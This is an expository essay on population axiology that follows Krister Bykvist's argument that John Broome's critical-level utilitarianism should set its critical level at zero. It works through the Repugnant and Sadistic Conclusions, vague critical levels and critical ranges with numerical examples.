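# Krister Bykvist on population ethics, critical levels and the neutral range

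## The problem before 2007: how good must a life be for its addition to improve the world?

Krister Bykvist is a Swedish moral philosopher. He is Professor of Practical Philosophy at Stockholm University and a research leader at the Institute for Futures Studies, and he taught at Oxford from 2001 to 2013. He works on the nature of value, moral uncertainty and responsibility to future generations, and has long asked when adding a person makes the world better.

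This question belongs to population axiology, the theory of which populations are better than others when they differ in who exists and how many people there are. It leaves open what anyone ought to do. Philosophers in this field usually assign each life a number, its lifetime well-being, which represents how good the whole life is for the person who lives it. A life at zero is neutral, neither good nor bad for that person.

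Total utilitarianism ranks populations by the sum of everyone's well-being, so adding any life above zero improves the world. It also ranks 200,000 people at 1, a total of 200,000, above a thousand people at 100, a total of 100,000. Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the view implies that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better, other things being equal. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

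Rejecting total utilitarianism is not enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains with another of Parfit's arguments. The argument starts with a population of people with excellent lives. An equal number of people are then added, who have no contact with the first group and whose lives are good but less so. It seems odd to call the result worse, since nobody has lost anything. Welfare is then equalized across the two groups at a level slightly above their joint average, which looks like an improvement. So, if any two populations can be ranked, the larger, equal population is better than the original, though everyone in it is worse off than anyone was at the start. Repeating these steps enough times leads to a vast population with lives barely worth living.

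### The intuition of neutrality

One natural reaction is that the added people should never have counted. John Broome took this reaction seriously in *Weighing Lives* (2004), the book Bykvist later responded to, and named it the intuition of neutrality. It holds that, over a wide range of well-being, adding a person is neither good nor bad in itself, leaving aside that person's effects on others. Jan Narveson had already put the idea in a slogan: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

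In a later paper, *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, Broome argues that the intuition cannot just reflect a shortage of resources. If newcomers harm the rest of us by more than their own lives are worth, the same must be true, on average, of people already alive, and we do not think it good to be rid of them. The intuition does have limits, since nearly everyone thinks it bad to add a life full of suffering, and some think it good to add a superb one. Broome calls the range between these the neutral range.

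The idea of a neutral range faces a problem if "neutral" means "equally good", because there can then be at most one neutral level. Cullity (2005), in a review of *Weighing Lives*, gives an example with three people at 10 and a neutral range from 0 to 10. A fourth person could be added at either 10 or 1. Each enlarged population would have to be exactly as good as the original, and therefore as good as the other. But the population with the fourth person at 10 is better, since it is better for her and the same for everyone else.

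Broome then tries a looser reading. Two populations may be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and yet they are not equally good. The contradiction disappears, because "neither better nor worse" does not carry over from one pair to the next in the way equality does. What appears instead is a defect that Broome calls greediness. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, illustrates it with these populations, where 1 and 3 both lie in the neutral range:

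| | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | does not exist |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

C is better than B, since Cain gains more than Eve loses and the result is more equal. If A were better than C, it would also be better than B, which the neutral range rules out. So A is not better than C. But moving from A to C harms Eve and adds someone at a neutral level, and a bad thing plus a neutral thing ought to be bad overall, so Cain's supposedly neutral existence must have offset Eve's loss.

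Cullity argues that we cannot keep the neutral range by insisting that a bad thing plus a neutral thing is bad. Take three possible people and three populations: F = (10, 1, –), G = (1, –, 10) and H = (–, 10, 1), where a dash means that the person does not exist. Any two of these populations share exactly one person and otherwise differ only in which lives in the neutral range they contain. Judged by the shared person's well-being, F is better than G, G is better than H, and H is better than F. This cycle does not depend on summing well-being, so rejecting utilitarianism would not remove it.

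Broome thinks the practical consequences of greedy neutrality are worse than its oddity. Climate change will kill many people and change how many people ever live. If changes in population are neutral in the greedy way, they may cancel out the badness of all those deaths, and we would have to conclude that climate change is probably not bad. Broome finds this absurd and rejects the intuition of neutrality as a claim about goodness. It may still hold as a claim about duty, since a couple who could make the world better by having a child may do nothing wrong by choosing not to.

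### Broome's default theory

With the range gone, a single level remains at which adding a life makes the world neither better nor worse. Broome calls it the neutral level for existence; the more common name is the critical level. Write w for a person's lifetime well-being and v for the critical level. In the theory that *Weighing Lives* puts forward, the value of a population of n people is

(w₁ − v) + (w₂ − v) + … + (wₙ − v).

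A life above v adds value and a life below v takes value away. The choice of v affects comparisons only between populations of different sizes, because the formula subtracts the same total from populations of equal size. If v were 0, the formula would be total utilitarianism. Broome sets v above 0, and so distinguishes a life just good enough to be worth continuing from a life just good enough that it is better to have added it, both of which could be called "barely worth living".

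The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson had already proposed such a principle, called critical-level utilitarianism. In *Broome on Moral Goodness and Population Ethics*, Vallentyne gives a small example with v set at 2. Three people with wellbeing of 1, 2 and 3 score −1, 0 and 1, for a total of 0. Without the first person, the total rises to 1. On this principle, the world is better without her, even though her life was good for her and harmed nobody. Giving negative scores to good lives below v avoids the worst forms of the Repugnant Conclusion, but it also creates this problem.

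### The dilemma

Bykvist (2007), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ethically Neutral*, describes the theory as caught between two unwelcome conclusions. For example, let v be 5.

With v at 5, a thousand people at 100 score 1,000 × 95 = 95,000, and a hundred thousand people at 6 score 100,000 × 1 = 100,000, so the larger population counts as better. This is the Repugnant Conclusion with lives just above v instead of just above 0.

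Ten people at −10, whose lives are miserable, score 10 × (−15) = −150. Two hundred people at 4, whose lives are good for them, score 200 × (−1) = −200. The miserable population is therefore better, which is the Sadistic Conclusion. The result doesn't depend on these particular figures, since more misery only raises the number of good lives needed to produce it. If each of m miserable people is at −s, and each of n people with good lives falls short of v by a small amount e, the good lives come out worse as soon as n exceeds m(s + v)/e, which is 150 in the example.

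The table shows whether a better choice of v can help. It keeps the thousand people at 100 and the ten at −10, and lists what ranks above or below them as v changes.

| v | 1,000 people at 100 | A crowd that counts as better | Ten people at −10 | Good lives that count as worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99,000 | 100,000 people at 2 (100,000) | −110 | 300 people at 0.5 (−150) |
| 5 | 95,000 | 100,000 people at 6 (100,000) | −150 | 200 people at 4 (−200) |
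| 50 | 50,000 | 100,000 people at 51 (100,000) | −600 | 700 people at 49 (−700) |

With v at 50, the Repugnant Conclusion is much less troubling. The members of the large population have fairly good lives, and Bykvist grants that such a population could be better than a much smaller one with very good lives. But 700 people whose lives are nearly as good as those in the large population now count as worse than ten people in misery. Lowering v to 1 makes this Sadistic Conclusion easier to accept, because the 700 lives are then hardly good at all. But it makes the Repugnant Conclusion harder to accept, because the lives in the large population are then barely better than those 700. The Sadistic Conclusion disappears only at v = 0, where the Repugnant Conclusion returns in full.

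### Where the Sadistic Conclusion came from

Bykvist helped formulate the conclusion he later pressed against Broome. It appears in Arrhenius and Bykvist's 1995 study of the ethics of energy policy, *Future Generations and Interpersonal Compensations: Moral Aspects of Energy Use*, which the Swedish agency NUTEK paid for. This is the title on the title page, but both men's later bibliographies list the study as *Interpersonal Compensations and Moral Duties to Future Generations* (Bykvist's has "compensation" in the singular), which has caused some confusion.

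Arrhenius and Bykvist open the study with cases such as a uranium mine that sickens its neighbours for the slight benefit of millions, and an overcrowded future earth, and then look for a theory that can handle them. They raise the Sadistic Conclusion as an objection to theories that give weight to average well-being. On such theories, it can be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare, even though neither addition affects anyone who already exists. They call this conclusion "probably the most repulsive one formulated in this essay". One of their examples uses a theory on which a population's value is its average plus its total welfare. If the population starts with one person at 100, adding two people at 1 each gives a value of 34 + 102 = 136, while adding one person at −4 gives 48 + 96 = 144.

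They also wrote that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion was the most important of the conditions, a ranking Bykvist reversed in 2007. Their own theory avoided both conclusions, but it sometimes ranked an unequal population with a smaller total above an equal one of the same size with a larger total, which they admitted was a major drawback.

In his Uppsala dissertation, *Future Generations* (2000), Arrhenius directs the objection at critical-level utilitarianism. As in 1995, he reserves the name "Sadistic Conclusion" for additions to an existing population. When comparing separate populations, he uses a stronger claim, the "Very Sadistic Conclusion", that however many people suffer, and however badly, some population made up entirely of good lives counts as worse. Bykvist also compares separate populations in his 2007 article, but uses the name "Sadistic Conclusion".

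The difference hardly matters for Broome's theory, because the ten people at −10 change the total by −150 and the 200 people at 4 change it by −200, whoever else exists. It matters a good deal for average utilitarianism, which can favour adding a few miserable people to a very happy population over adding many people with modest lives, because the few may lower the average less. But average utilitarianism never ranks a population of only miserable lives above one of only good lives. The critical-level view is worse in this respect, because it can rank them that way.

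Erik Carlson found the addition version less terrible. He suggested that, if a population is already very happy, it need not be unreasonable to prefer adding one person whose welfare is just below zero over adding an enormous number of people with lives barely worth living. Arrhenius suspected that this judgement arises because people tend to think of lives barely worth living as bad for those who live them, which by definition they are not. He accepted that Carlson's case might be a reason for caution about the general condition. But the case does little to defend Broome's theory, which implies that it can be better to add bad lives even when the misery is extreme and the alternative is to add comfortably good lives.

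Arrhenius found another problem, which arises even when no one is miserable. With the critical level v at 5, a hundred people at 3 score −200 and three hundred people at 4 score −300. The second population therefore counts as worse, even though it is larger and perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than anyone in the first.

### A vague critical level

Broome saw the dilemma himself and responds by making v vague. In his view, a borderline zone, rather than an exact point, separates lives good enough to improve the world from lives that are not. To compare two populations, one applies the formula at every level in the zone. If one population comes out better at every level, it is better. If it comes out better at only some levels, one can neither assert nor deny that it is better.

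Suppose the zone runs from 0 to 10. The 100,000 people at 6 rank above the thousand at 100 only if v is below about 5.05, and the ten miserable people rank above the 200 at 4 only if v is above about 4.7. Each unwelcome ranking holds for only some values of v in the zone, so neither is definitely true. This helps only partly, since 100,000 people at 11 would still definitely rank above the thousand at 100, but a life at 11 is a good deal better than one at 6.

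The problems with this view resemble those that defeated the intuition of neutrality. Cullity compares four people at 10, 10, 5 and 5 with three people at 10, 10 and 1. The smaller population has a lower total and a lower average, its worst-off member is worse off, and no one who lives in both populations does better in it. With v at 0, the smaller population scores 21 and the larger 30. With v at 10, they score −9 and −10, so the smaller one ranks higher. If the zone runs from 0 to 10, we therefore cannot even say that the smaller population is worse. A narrower zone makes such cases less glaring, but similar ones can always be built. Narrowing it also brings back the two conclusions the zone was meant to soften. Broome settles for whatever width gives the least implausible compromise and concedes that a wide borderline has implications he calls "incredible". Bykvist accepted that concession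 and asked instead why v had to be above zero at all.

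## 2007: Bykvist's case for a critical level of zero, and Broome's reply

Total utilitarians set v at zero, the level of a neutral life, which is the obvious choice. Broome resists this because he distrusts the notion of a life that is neutral for a person, and because he thinks such a life, if the notion makes sense, is too poor to be worth adding to the world. Bykvist first addresses Broome's doubt about the notion.

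### Defining a neutral life

Broome argues that "neutral for a person" cannot mean "as good for her as never having existed". Someone who never exists has no level of well-being, not even zero, so there is nothing to compare. Bykvist agrees, but he points out that *Weighing Lives* already contains the materials for a definition that avoids the comparison. He builds it up as follows:

- A life is neutral for a person at a time if stopping then would be exactly as good for her as continuing in the same way.
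- A life is constantly neutral if it is neutral for her at all times.
- A whole life is neutral for her if it is exactly as good for her as a constantly neutral life, good for her if it is better than that, and bad for her if it is worse.

We compare a shorter life with a longer one, and then a whole life with a constantly neutral one, but never a life with the person's non-existence. The definition also covers lives that are not neutral at any moment. If well-being adds up over time, a life with twenty years at 1 followed by twenty years at −1 is exactly as good as a constantly neutral life, and so is neutral overall.

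Bykvist is not sure that this is the best definition, or that we need one. But Broome had tentatively suggested it before dismissing the idea of a life worth living as not especially useful. Bykvist finds that dismissal surprising in someone with a broadly utilitarian outlook. If well-being is good and ill-being is bad, whether it is better to create someone seems to depend heavily on whether her life would be good or bad for her.

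Brown (2023), in *Better than nothing*, finds that this kind of definition suits only some theories of well-being. Suppose a life is as good as its average level of pleasure. Then a life of steady, intense pleasure gets no better by continuing, and neither does a life of steady, mild pleasure. Both count as constantly neutral, although the first is better, so the definition does not give a single zero. Brown proves that no definition based on how a life's value changes over time can supply a zero for every possible way of valuing lives. This limit does not affect Broome's theory, which adds up well-being over time and so gives every constantly neutral life a total of zero.

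### Can it be better for someone to exist?

In a longer paper from the same year, *The Benefits of Coming into Existence*, Bykvist (2007) defends the point on which he and Broome agree. He distinguishes two kinds of benefit. A person enjoys an absolute benefit when she is in a state that is good for her, and a comparative benefit when she is in a state that is better for her than some alternative. A lottery winner who can now lead a rich and fulfilling life gets both. A dying cancer patient whose treatment eases her suffering without ending it gets only the comparative kind. Bykvist holds that creating someone can benefit or harm her absolutely, because her life can be good or bad for her, but that it can never do so comparatively.

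Bykvist relies on actualism, the view that an individual must exist in a world to have any properties or stand in any relations there, so in a world without Ann, nothing is good, bad or neutral for Ann. Nils Holtug had argued that non-existence has zero value for a person because nothing good or bad befalls her. Broome objected that having no value is different from having zero value, because logic has no temperature but is not therefore colder than the ocean. Bykvist adds that Ann does not exist in that world, so nothing there can be neutral for her. He also shows that if "neutral for her" meant only "neither good nor bad for her", everything would be neutral for everyone who does not exist, and an egalitarian could achieve perfect equality only by lowering the well-being of everyone alive to zero.

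Actualism alone does not settle whether existence can be better for people who do exist. For this Bykvist needs two further principles:

- **Accessibility:** if p is better (or worse) for someone than q, then p would still be better (or worse) for her than q if p obtained.
- **Converse:** p is better for someone than q if and only if q is worse for her than p.

Suppose that existing is better for Ann than never existing. Converse implies that never existing is worse for her. Accessibility implies that it would still be worse for her if she had never existed. But nothing could be worse for her if she had never existed, so the supposition is false. The same reasoning shows that existing cannot be worse for her either.

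Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, reject Accessibility. They argue that the relation "better for" holds between two states of affairs and a person. States of affairs are abstract and exist whether or not they obtain. Since Ann also exists, the relation can hold now, even though it would not hold if she had never lived. They think Accessibility seems generally true because we usually compare outcomes in which the person exists either way.

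Bykvist had already raised a difficulty for comparisons that hold only if the person exists. Suppose an act is wrong if its outcome is worse for someone and better for no one, and not wrong if its outcome is worse for no one. A couple could have a child whose life would be miserable. If they have her, her existence is worse for her than non-existence, and having her is wrong. If they don't, having her would have been worse for no one, and so would not have been wrong. Whether the act is wrong thus depends on whether they do it, so the principle can't guide them while they are still deciding. Bykvist grants that one can avoid the problem by judging outcomes by the absolute goods and bads in them, but he thinks the comparison with non-existence then plays no part in the judgement.

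Rabinowicz offered a different defence, based on an imagined guardian angel who cares only about Ann. If Ann's life is terrible, the angel could surely prefer, for her sake, that she had never been born, and this seems to show that non-existence is better for her. Bykvist accepts the preference but explains it by what he calls preventive value. A vaccine is usually good because of the illness it prevents, and never being born can likewise prevent a terrible life. In that limited sense non-existence can be better than existence, but it is not a benefit, since nobody could enjoy it. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz make the angel's preference a criterion of what is better for a person. They admit that this is circular as an analysis if "for her sake" just means "considering only what is better for her".

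In *Being and Well-Being* (2015), Bykvist replaced the question raised by Accessibility with the question of whether a state of affairs could make things better for the person. In *Persson's Merely Possible Persons* (2020), Bykvist and Campbell argued that a good life can give us a reason to create someone. On their view, this does not require that the life be better for her than non-existence, or that things can go better or worse for merely possible people. In *Comparing existence and non-existence* (2021), Greaves and Cusbert replied that the metaphysical argument against comparing the two proves too much, since it would imply that no world is better than any other for anyone. They suggested that judgements about what is better for someone compare possible lives, without the person herself as a third term, which leaves open whether existence can be better than non-existence.

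This dispute matters less for the critical level than one might expect. Bykvist's definition of a neutral life works whoever is right, as Rabinowicz recognised in 2009 when he cited it as an alternative to his own. If Bykvist is wrong about comparative benefits, a positive v looks less plausible. On Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's view, adding someone whose life is good but below v is better for her and worse for nobody, yet Broome's formula implies that it makes the world worse. They argue that one outcome can be better than another only if it would be better for someone who would exist in one of them, which rules out every positive critical level.

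### A life in a coma

Broome could still want a positive v to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but Bykvist shows that this motive is weak given Broome's own views. Broome thinks we have reason to find the conclusion repugnant only if we accept the intuition of neutrality, which he rejects as a claim about goodness. He also distrusts our intuitions about very large numbers. Bykvist finds only two other arguments for a positive level in *Weighing Lives*.

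One consideration is how poor a constantly neutral life would be. At every moment it would be no better than dying, and Broome suggests that this is "perhaps as bad as life in a coma". It would very plausibly be better if such a life never started. If so, a life at zero is below the critical level, so v must be positive.

Bykvist argues that this badness must be impersonal. If it were badness for the person, it would be better for her to die than to carry on, and her life would not be constantly neutral. Brown makes the same point about comatose lives in general. Anyone who thinks such a life is bad should think it would be better if it were shorter, and so that it gets worse as it goes on.

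Elsewhere in the book, Broome suggests that a life in a coma is bad because it is meaningless. But his theory is welfarist: the value of a world depends only on how much well-being people have and how it is distributed. Bykvist looks for a place where meaninglessness could fit. It cannot lower the person's own well-being, for the reason just given. Nor can it lie in the distribution between people, since whether her life is meaningless does not depend on how well others fare. The only place left is the distribution of well-being over the course of her life, which for the coma is

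(0, 0, 0, …, 0).

A very different life can have the same distribution of well-being as the life in a coma. Someone might be engaged in worthwhile projects, with her displeasure in the struggle always balanced by the pleasure of anticipation, and her joy in success balanced by fatigue. Her life is neutral for her at every moment, but it is not meaningless. Since the two distributions are identical, a welfarist cannot call one life worse than the other. Broome must either give up welfarism or count meaning as part of well-being. If he counts meaning, the life in a coma falls below zero and is not evidence about lives at zero.

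The argument defeats the coma example but does not show that v is zero. A welfarist can consistently hold that every life at zero makes the world a little worse, including the life of balanced struggle and success. But that claim is much less obvious than the claim about the coma, which was supposed to support it.

### The value of longevity

Broome's other argument begins with a couple who can either extend the life of their existing child or have a new baby. Most people would find it obvious that the couple should extend the child's life, even if the total well-being would be the same. Broome takes this to show that we value longevity, in the sense that it is better to divide a fixed total of time lived at a fixed level of well-being among fewer lives. He illustrates this with two distributions over four periods, where a dash means the person is not alive.

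| | t1 | t2 | t3 | t4 | Value of the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: person p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 − v |
| C: person q | – | – | – | – | |
| D: person p | 1 | 1 | – | – | 4 − 2v |
| D: person q | – | – | 1 | 1 | |

C is better than D by exactly v. If v is zero, the two are equally good, and the theory gives longevity no value of its own.

Arrhenius (2008), in *Life Extension versus Replacement*, shows that the formula favours fewer lives whatever their length. It ranks five billion people above ten billion with the same total well-being, even if everybody lives for a hundred years. Given a fixed total of misery, it also favours concentrating it in a few long, horrible lives over spreading it among more lives that are each less bad. Broome was unsure whether giving a 100-year-old another century is better than having a new person live for a century, but the formula implies that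 it is.

Bykvist doubts that our reaction to the couple's choice has much to do with longevity in this sense. Letting their child die makes someone worse off, but not having the baby makes nobody worse off. Broome's principle does not reflect this difference. It ranks C above D by the same amount even when the choice comes before anyone is born and the short-lived person in D is not the person who would have lived long in C. Arrhenius makes the point with another choice. The couple can extend their child's life and have a second child who will live briefly, or let the first child die early and have a different second child who will live long. If the long life is worth 80 and the short one 40, both options score 120 − 2v. But Arrhenius supposes that most people would prefer the first option, in which no one is made worse off.

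The reaction also comes partly from beliefs about what parents owe their children. Parents have special duties to the children they already have, but no such duties to children they have not yet created. Bykvist therefore thinks the intuition is more about what the couple ought to do than about which outcome is better, and so is a poor test of a theory of goodness.

Even if we take the intuition at face value, a modest v will not capture it. Arrhenius supposes that an only child would have eighty very good years. If the couple have a second child, that child will have eighty such years, but the first will have only forty-one. Counting each year as 1, having one child scores 80 − v and having two scores 121 − 2v, so having the second child is better unless v is at least 41. If the first child would lose only ten years, v would have to be at least 70. Many people would refuse the exchange however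 happy the new child would be, and to match their view v would have to approach the level of a blissful life.

A level that high makes the Sadistic Conclusion much worse, since a few miserable lives can then count as better than a larger number of lives with forty very good years each. So v must be high to fit the intuition about longevity, but the theory's other results are hardest to believe when v is that high.

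### Broome's reply

In his 2007 reply, Broome doubts whether "a life worth living" has a clear sense for whole lives. Someone partway through her life can ask whether it would be better for her to go on than to stop, but no one faces a similar choice about a life as a whole. Brown's results give this doubt some support, since no definition of this type suits every theory of well-being. Still, even if Broome declines to call lives above the level of a constantly neutral life "worth living", he needs that level to state his own view, because v is positive only relative to it.

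On longevity, Broome appeals to impartiality. He starts with the judgement that C is better than D, then modifies D by replacing p with another person who lives through the same two periods at the same level. If goodness is impartial between people, modified D is exactly as good as D, so C must be better than modified D too. But nobody in modified D is worse off than she would have been in C, so C's superiority cannot depend on someone's being made worse off.

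This is a problem for Bykvist, because if harm to p made D a worse outcome than C, it would also make D worse than modified D, and that ranking would not be impartial. Bykvist would do better to say that the harm affects what the couple ought to do, which fits his point about parental duty.

But impartiality requires only that D and modified D compare with C in the same way, not that C is better than D. Someone who finds it plausible that C and modified D are equally good, since they contain the same total well-being and no one loses, can use this requirement to conclude that C and D are equally good. We must reject one of the two intuitions, and Bykvist has offered an explanation of why the one about the couple might mislead us. Broome's reply does not address the objection about the coma.

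### Bykvist's advice

Bykvist advises Broome to be "less sadistic". He argues that Broome, given his broadly utilitarian commitments, should accept the Repugnant Conclusion and avoid the Sadistic Conclusion by setting the critical level at zero, the level of a life that is neutral for the person living it. In Bykvist's view, zero is the natural level for a utilitarian, and Broome's reasons for going higher fail. Bykvist does not argue that total utilitarianism is true, and he grants that a life's being neutral for a person does not by itself settle whether adding it is neutral for the world. Someone without Broome's utilitarian commitments could therefore accept every step of the argument and still reject the Repugnant Conclusion.

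Broome could even keep some vagueness, since it is plausibly vague which lives are neutral for people, and this would be less troubling than his own wide zone. Suppose the boundary between good and bad lives falls somewhere between −1 and 1. Wherever it lies, a life at 4 is good and a life at −10 is bad, so two hundred people at 4 definitely rank above ten people at −10. With Broome's zone from 0 to 10, that ranking was indeterminate. The Repugnant Conclusion would still follow, however, because a hundred thousand people at 2 would still definitely rank above a thousand people at 100.

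## The neutral range after 2007, and Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

Bykvist's 2007 article mentions a wide, vague borderline but sets it aside. Other philosophers later developed theories of a neutral range, which bear on his argument for a critical level of zero because they suggest a way out of the dilemma he raised against Broome. If no single level is critical, perhaps neither the Repugnant nor the Sadistic Conclusion follows.

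### A vague level and a real range

Broome's vague zone and the neutral range that Rabinowicz defends both involve comparing populations at each critical level in a range. The views differ when the ranking of two populations depends on which level is used. For Broome, it is then indeterminate which population is better. For Rabinowicz, it is definitely true that neither is better, and the two are incommensurable.

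The theory is now usually called critical-range utilitarianism. One population is better than another if it scores higher on Broome's formula at every value of v in the range. Populations of the same size are always comparable, since v does not affect their ranking. Populations of different sizes are never exactly equally good, because their scores are equal at one value of v at most.

Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *The structure of critical sets*, distinguish this theory from the similar critical-band utilitarianism, which requires only that a population score at least as high at every level. The two theories differ only at the ends of the range. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 5 inclusive, and we add a person at exactly 5. She raises the score at every level below 5 and leaves it unchanged at 5. On the band theory the world is better with her, and on the range theory it is incommensurable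 with the world without her. Many authors had treated the two theories as one, and none of the examples below depends on the difference. Bossert and colleagues also show that, under mild assumptions, the neutral levels cannot have gaps, so if lives at 1 and 4 are neutral, a life at 3 is too.

Besides greediness, Broome had two complaints about such ranges. One was that they look ad hoc. Ordinary cases of incommensurability involve a clash of values, such as patriotism against love of one's family, but nothing seems to clash when we add a person. Rabinowicz answers with an account on which one thing is better than another if we are required to prefer it. One person might favour adding people whose lives are above 1, and another only those whose lives are above 4. If both preferences are permissible, adding someone whose life is between 1 and 4 makes the population neither better nor worse,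 and this explanation doesn't require a clash of values.

Broome also objected that the top of the range must be fuzzy, which would leave no level definitely inside it. His argument assumes that if it is indeterminate whether x is better than y, it is also indeterminate whether y is better than x. Erik Carlson found a counterexample. Suppose one philosopher has rhetorical skill and another has none, they are equally good in every other respect, and it is vague whether rhetoric counts towards being a good philosopher. It is then indeterminate whether the skilled one is better, but the other is definitely not better. Similarly, it may be indeterminate whether adding a life near the top of the range improves the world, but adding it definitely doesn't make the world worse. Broome acknowledged the strength of Carlson's criticism in a late footnote to *Weighing Lives*.

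### Is greedy neutrality a fault?

Greediness is the more serious objection. In an example where the neutral range runs from 0 to 5, one person falls from 80 to 30 while 100 people come into existence at 3. With v at 0, the score rises from 80 to 330. With v at 5, it falls from 75 to −175. The two levels give opposite rankings, so the result is not worse, even though the only original person has lost most of her welfare. Adding the same 100 people could offset a loss of almost 300.

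Rabinowicz replies that Broome uses "neutral" in two senses. In the stronger sense, a neutral change leaves the value of the world exactly as it was, so combining it with a loss should still be bad. In the weaker sense, a neutral change makes the world neither better nor worse. Adding people within the range is neutral only in the weaker sense, so it may offset a loss. Rabinowicz points out that Broome introduced the intuition in the weaker sense and moved to the stronger one when he criticised it. He adds that if the zone of vagueness in Broome's own theory runs from 0 to 5, Broome cannot say that the outcome in the example is worse either.

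This shows that greedy neutrality is consistent, but it is weaker evidence that greedy neutrality is what attracted people to the intuition. Narveson's slogan was appealing partly because newcomers seemed not to count against the people already here, but on Rabinowicz's reading they do.

Rabinowicz credits Bykvist with one point in this defence. On Rabinowicz's view of existence, adding someone at 3 is better for her and worse for nobody. If every such change improved the world, there would be no neutral range above zero. Rabinowicz must therefore restrict the principle that a change is an improvement if it benefits someone and harms no one, applying it only when the same people exist in both outcomes. Bykvist doesn't face this problem, because he denies that existing can be better for a person than never existing.

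### Misery that is not worse than good lives

Greediness is harder to accept when one of the populations is miserable. Compare ten people at −10 with 38 people at 1, again with a range from 0 to 5. At v = 0 the scores are −100 and 38. At v = 5 they are −150 and −152. The population of good lives is therefore not better than the miserable one. In 2020 Johan Gustafsson called this kind of result the Weak Sadistic Conclusion, which is that for any population of bad lives, there is some population of good lives that is not better. A fixed critical level of 5 has the stronger implication that the miserable population is better. The range avoids that implication, but it also doesn't imply the seemingly obvious claim that the miserable population is worse.

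The problem is that lives between 0 and 5 are good for the people who live them but do not improve the world. As a remedy, Rabinowicz suggested at the end of his 2009 paper that perhaps there is also a range of lives that are neither better nor worse for a person than non-existence, and that the two ranges coincide. Every life that is good for someone would then improve the world.

Gustafsson reached a similar theory by adding a fourth category, "undistinguished", to good, bad and neutral. It covers things that are incommensurable with a neutral thing. Such things cannot be good, bad or neutral, because they would then be better than, worse than or exactly as good as the neutral thing. If the lives from 0 to 5 are undistinguished for the people who live them, the 38 people at 1 do not have good lives. Good lives start above 5, so any population of good lives scores above zero and any population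 of bad lives scores below zero at every level in the range. The theory therefore avoids the Weak Sadistic Conclusion. It also makes the Repugnant Conclusion milder, since even the worst good life is well above the best bad one.

Bykvist's definition of a neutral life conflicts with both proposals. He compares every life with a constantly neutral one. If any two lives can be compared, each life is better than, worse than or exactly as good as that standard, so only one level is neutral. Thornley notes in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* that a neutral range of this kind needs a standard that is not itself a life. Rabinowicz uses non-existence as the standard, but Bykvist's argument about existence rules out that comparison.

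Gustafsson instead denies that a constantly neutral life is neutral. He suggests that every life has simply being alive at some time as a component, and that this component is itself undistinguished, so a life with nothing good or bad in it is undistinguished as a whole. He finds some support in very short lives, since a few pleasant seconds hardly seem enough to make a life good, even if nothing in it is bad. But one could also say that such a life is very slightly good, and then the extra component isn't needed.

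### Thornley's objections

Even if the 38 people's lives are called undistinguished, they are still incommensurable with the ten in misery. Thornley builds on this with what he calls Maximal Greediness. Suppose a population has a thousand people at 100 who never suffer and 24,000 people at 1, whose lives contain only dreamless sleep and a little happiness. At v = 5 this population scores 95,000 − 96,000 = −1,000, while ten people at −10 score −150. So this world without suffering is not better than one in which everyone is miserable. Moving the range does not help, because any range will include some lives with only good and neutral components or some with only bad and neutral ones.

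Critical ranges also create sudden breaks. Suppose two kinds of life contain only happiness and dreamless sleep. One has a moment more happiness, which puts it at 5.01 instead of 4.99. At v = 5, a single life at 5.01 scores 0.01 and a million lives at 4.99 score −10,000. The million lives therefore cannot be better than the one, although they contain almost a million times as much happiness.

Thornley also thinks that these theories put incommensurability in the wrong place, because they allow it only between populations of different sizes. We may also be unable to rank two single lives, such as a turbulent life of great joys and sufferings and a drab life of Muzak and potatoes, and adding ketchup to the drab life does not make us able to rank them.

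He proposes instead that the rate at which happiness makes up for suffering is imprecise. If happiness has a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 and suffering has the remainder, one life is better than another only if it scores at least as high at every such weighting and higher at some. A life with 6 units of suffering is then bad if it has 4 units of happiness or fewer, good if it has 9 or more, and neither good nor bad if it has an amount in between. A life with no happiness or suffering is exactly neutral, and adding it leaves the value of the world unchanged. On this view, happy lives without suffering can no longer cancel anything good.

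This brings back the Repugnant Conclusion, because enough lives of dreamless sleep and one small pleasure would be better than any population of wonderful lives. Thornley accepts this and argues that it is less repugnant than it sounds, since an ordinary person in a drab life would be bored, and boredom is bad. On lives with nothing good or bad in them, his view is close to the one Bykvist wanted Broome to adopt.

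### The Mere Addition Paradox

Incommensurability might still be worth these costs if it resolved the paradoxes of population ethics. Parfit's argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, which adds people with modest lives and then evens out well-being, is a version of the best known of them, the Mere Addition Paradox. It can be put with three populations:

| | Members | Score at v = 0 | Score at v = 5 |
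|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 950 |
| A+ | the same 10, and 1,000 people at 1 | 2,000 | −3,050 |
| Z | 1,010 people at 3 | 3,030 | −2,020 |

Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, sets out the conditions that generate the problem:

- **Mere Addition:** adding people with good lives does not make a population worse. So A+ is not worse than A.
- **Inequality Aversion:** however many people are well off, if enough others are badly off, it is better for everyone to be at a given level in between. If 1,000 is enough here, Z is better than A+.
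- **No Repugnant Conclusion:** a crowd of lives barely worth living is not better than a population of excellent lives. So Z is not better than A.

These conditions conflict if every pair of populations can be ranked. "Not worse" then amounts to "at least as good", so A+ is at least as good as A. Since Z is better than A+, Z must also be better than A. Total utilitarianism ranks Z above A+ and A+ above A, so it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. A critical level of 5 ranks A first, then Z, then A+, so it violates Mere Addition.

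The range from 0 to 5 ranks Z above A+ and leaves A incommensurable with both. It breaks none of the conditions as worded above. This success is limited, because most people who reject the Repugnant Conclusion believe that A is better than Z, and the range does not imply that. It also does not imply that A+ is at least as good as A.

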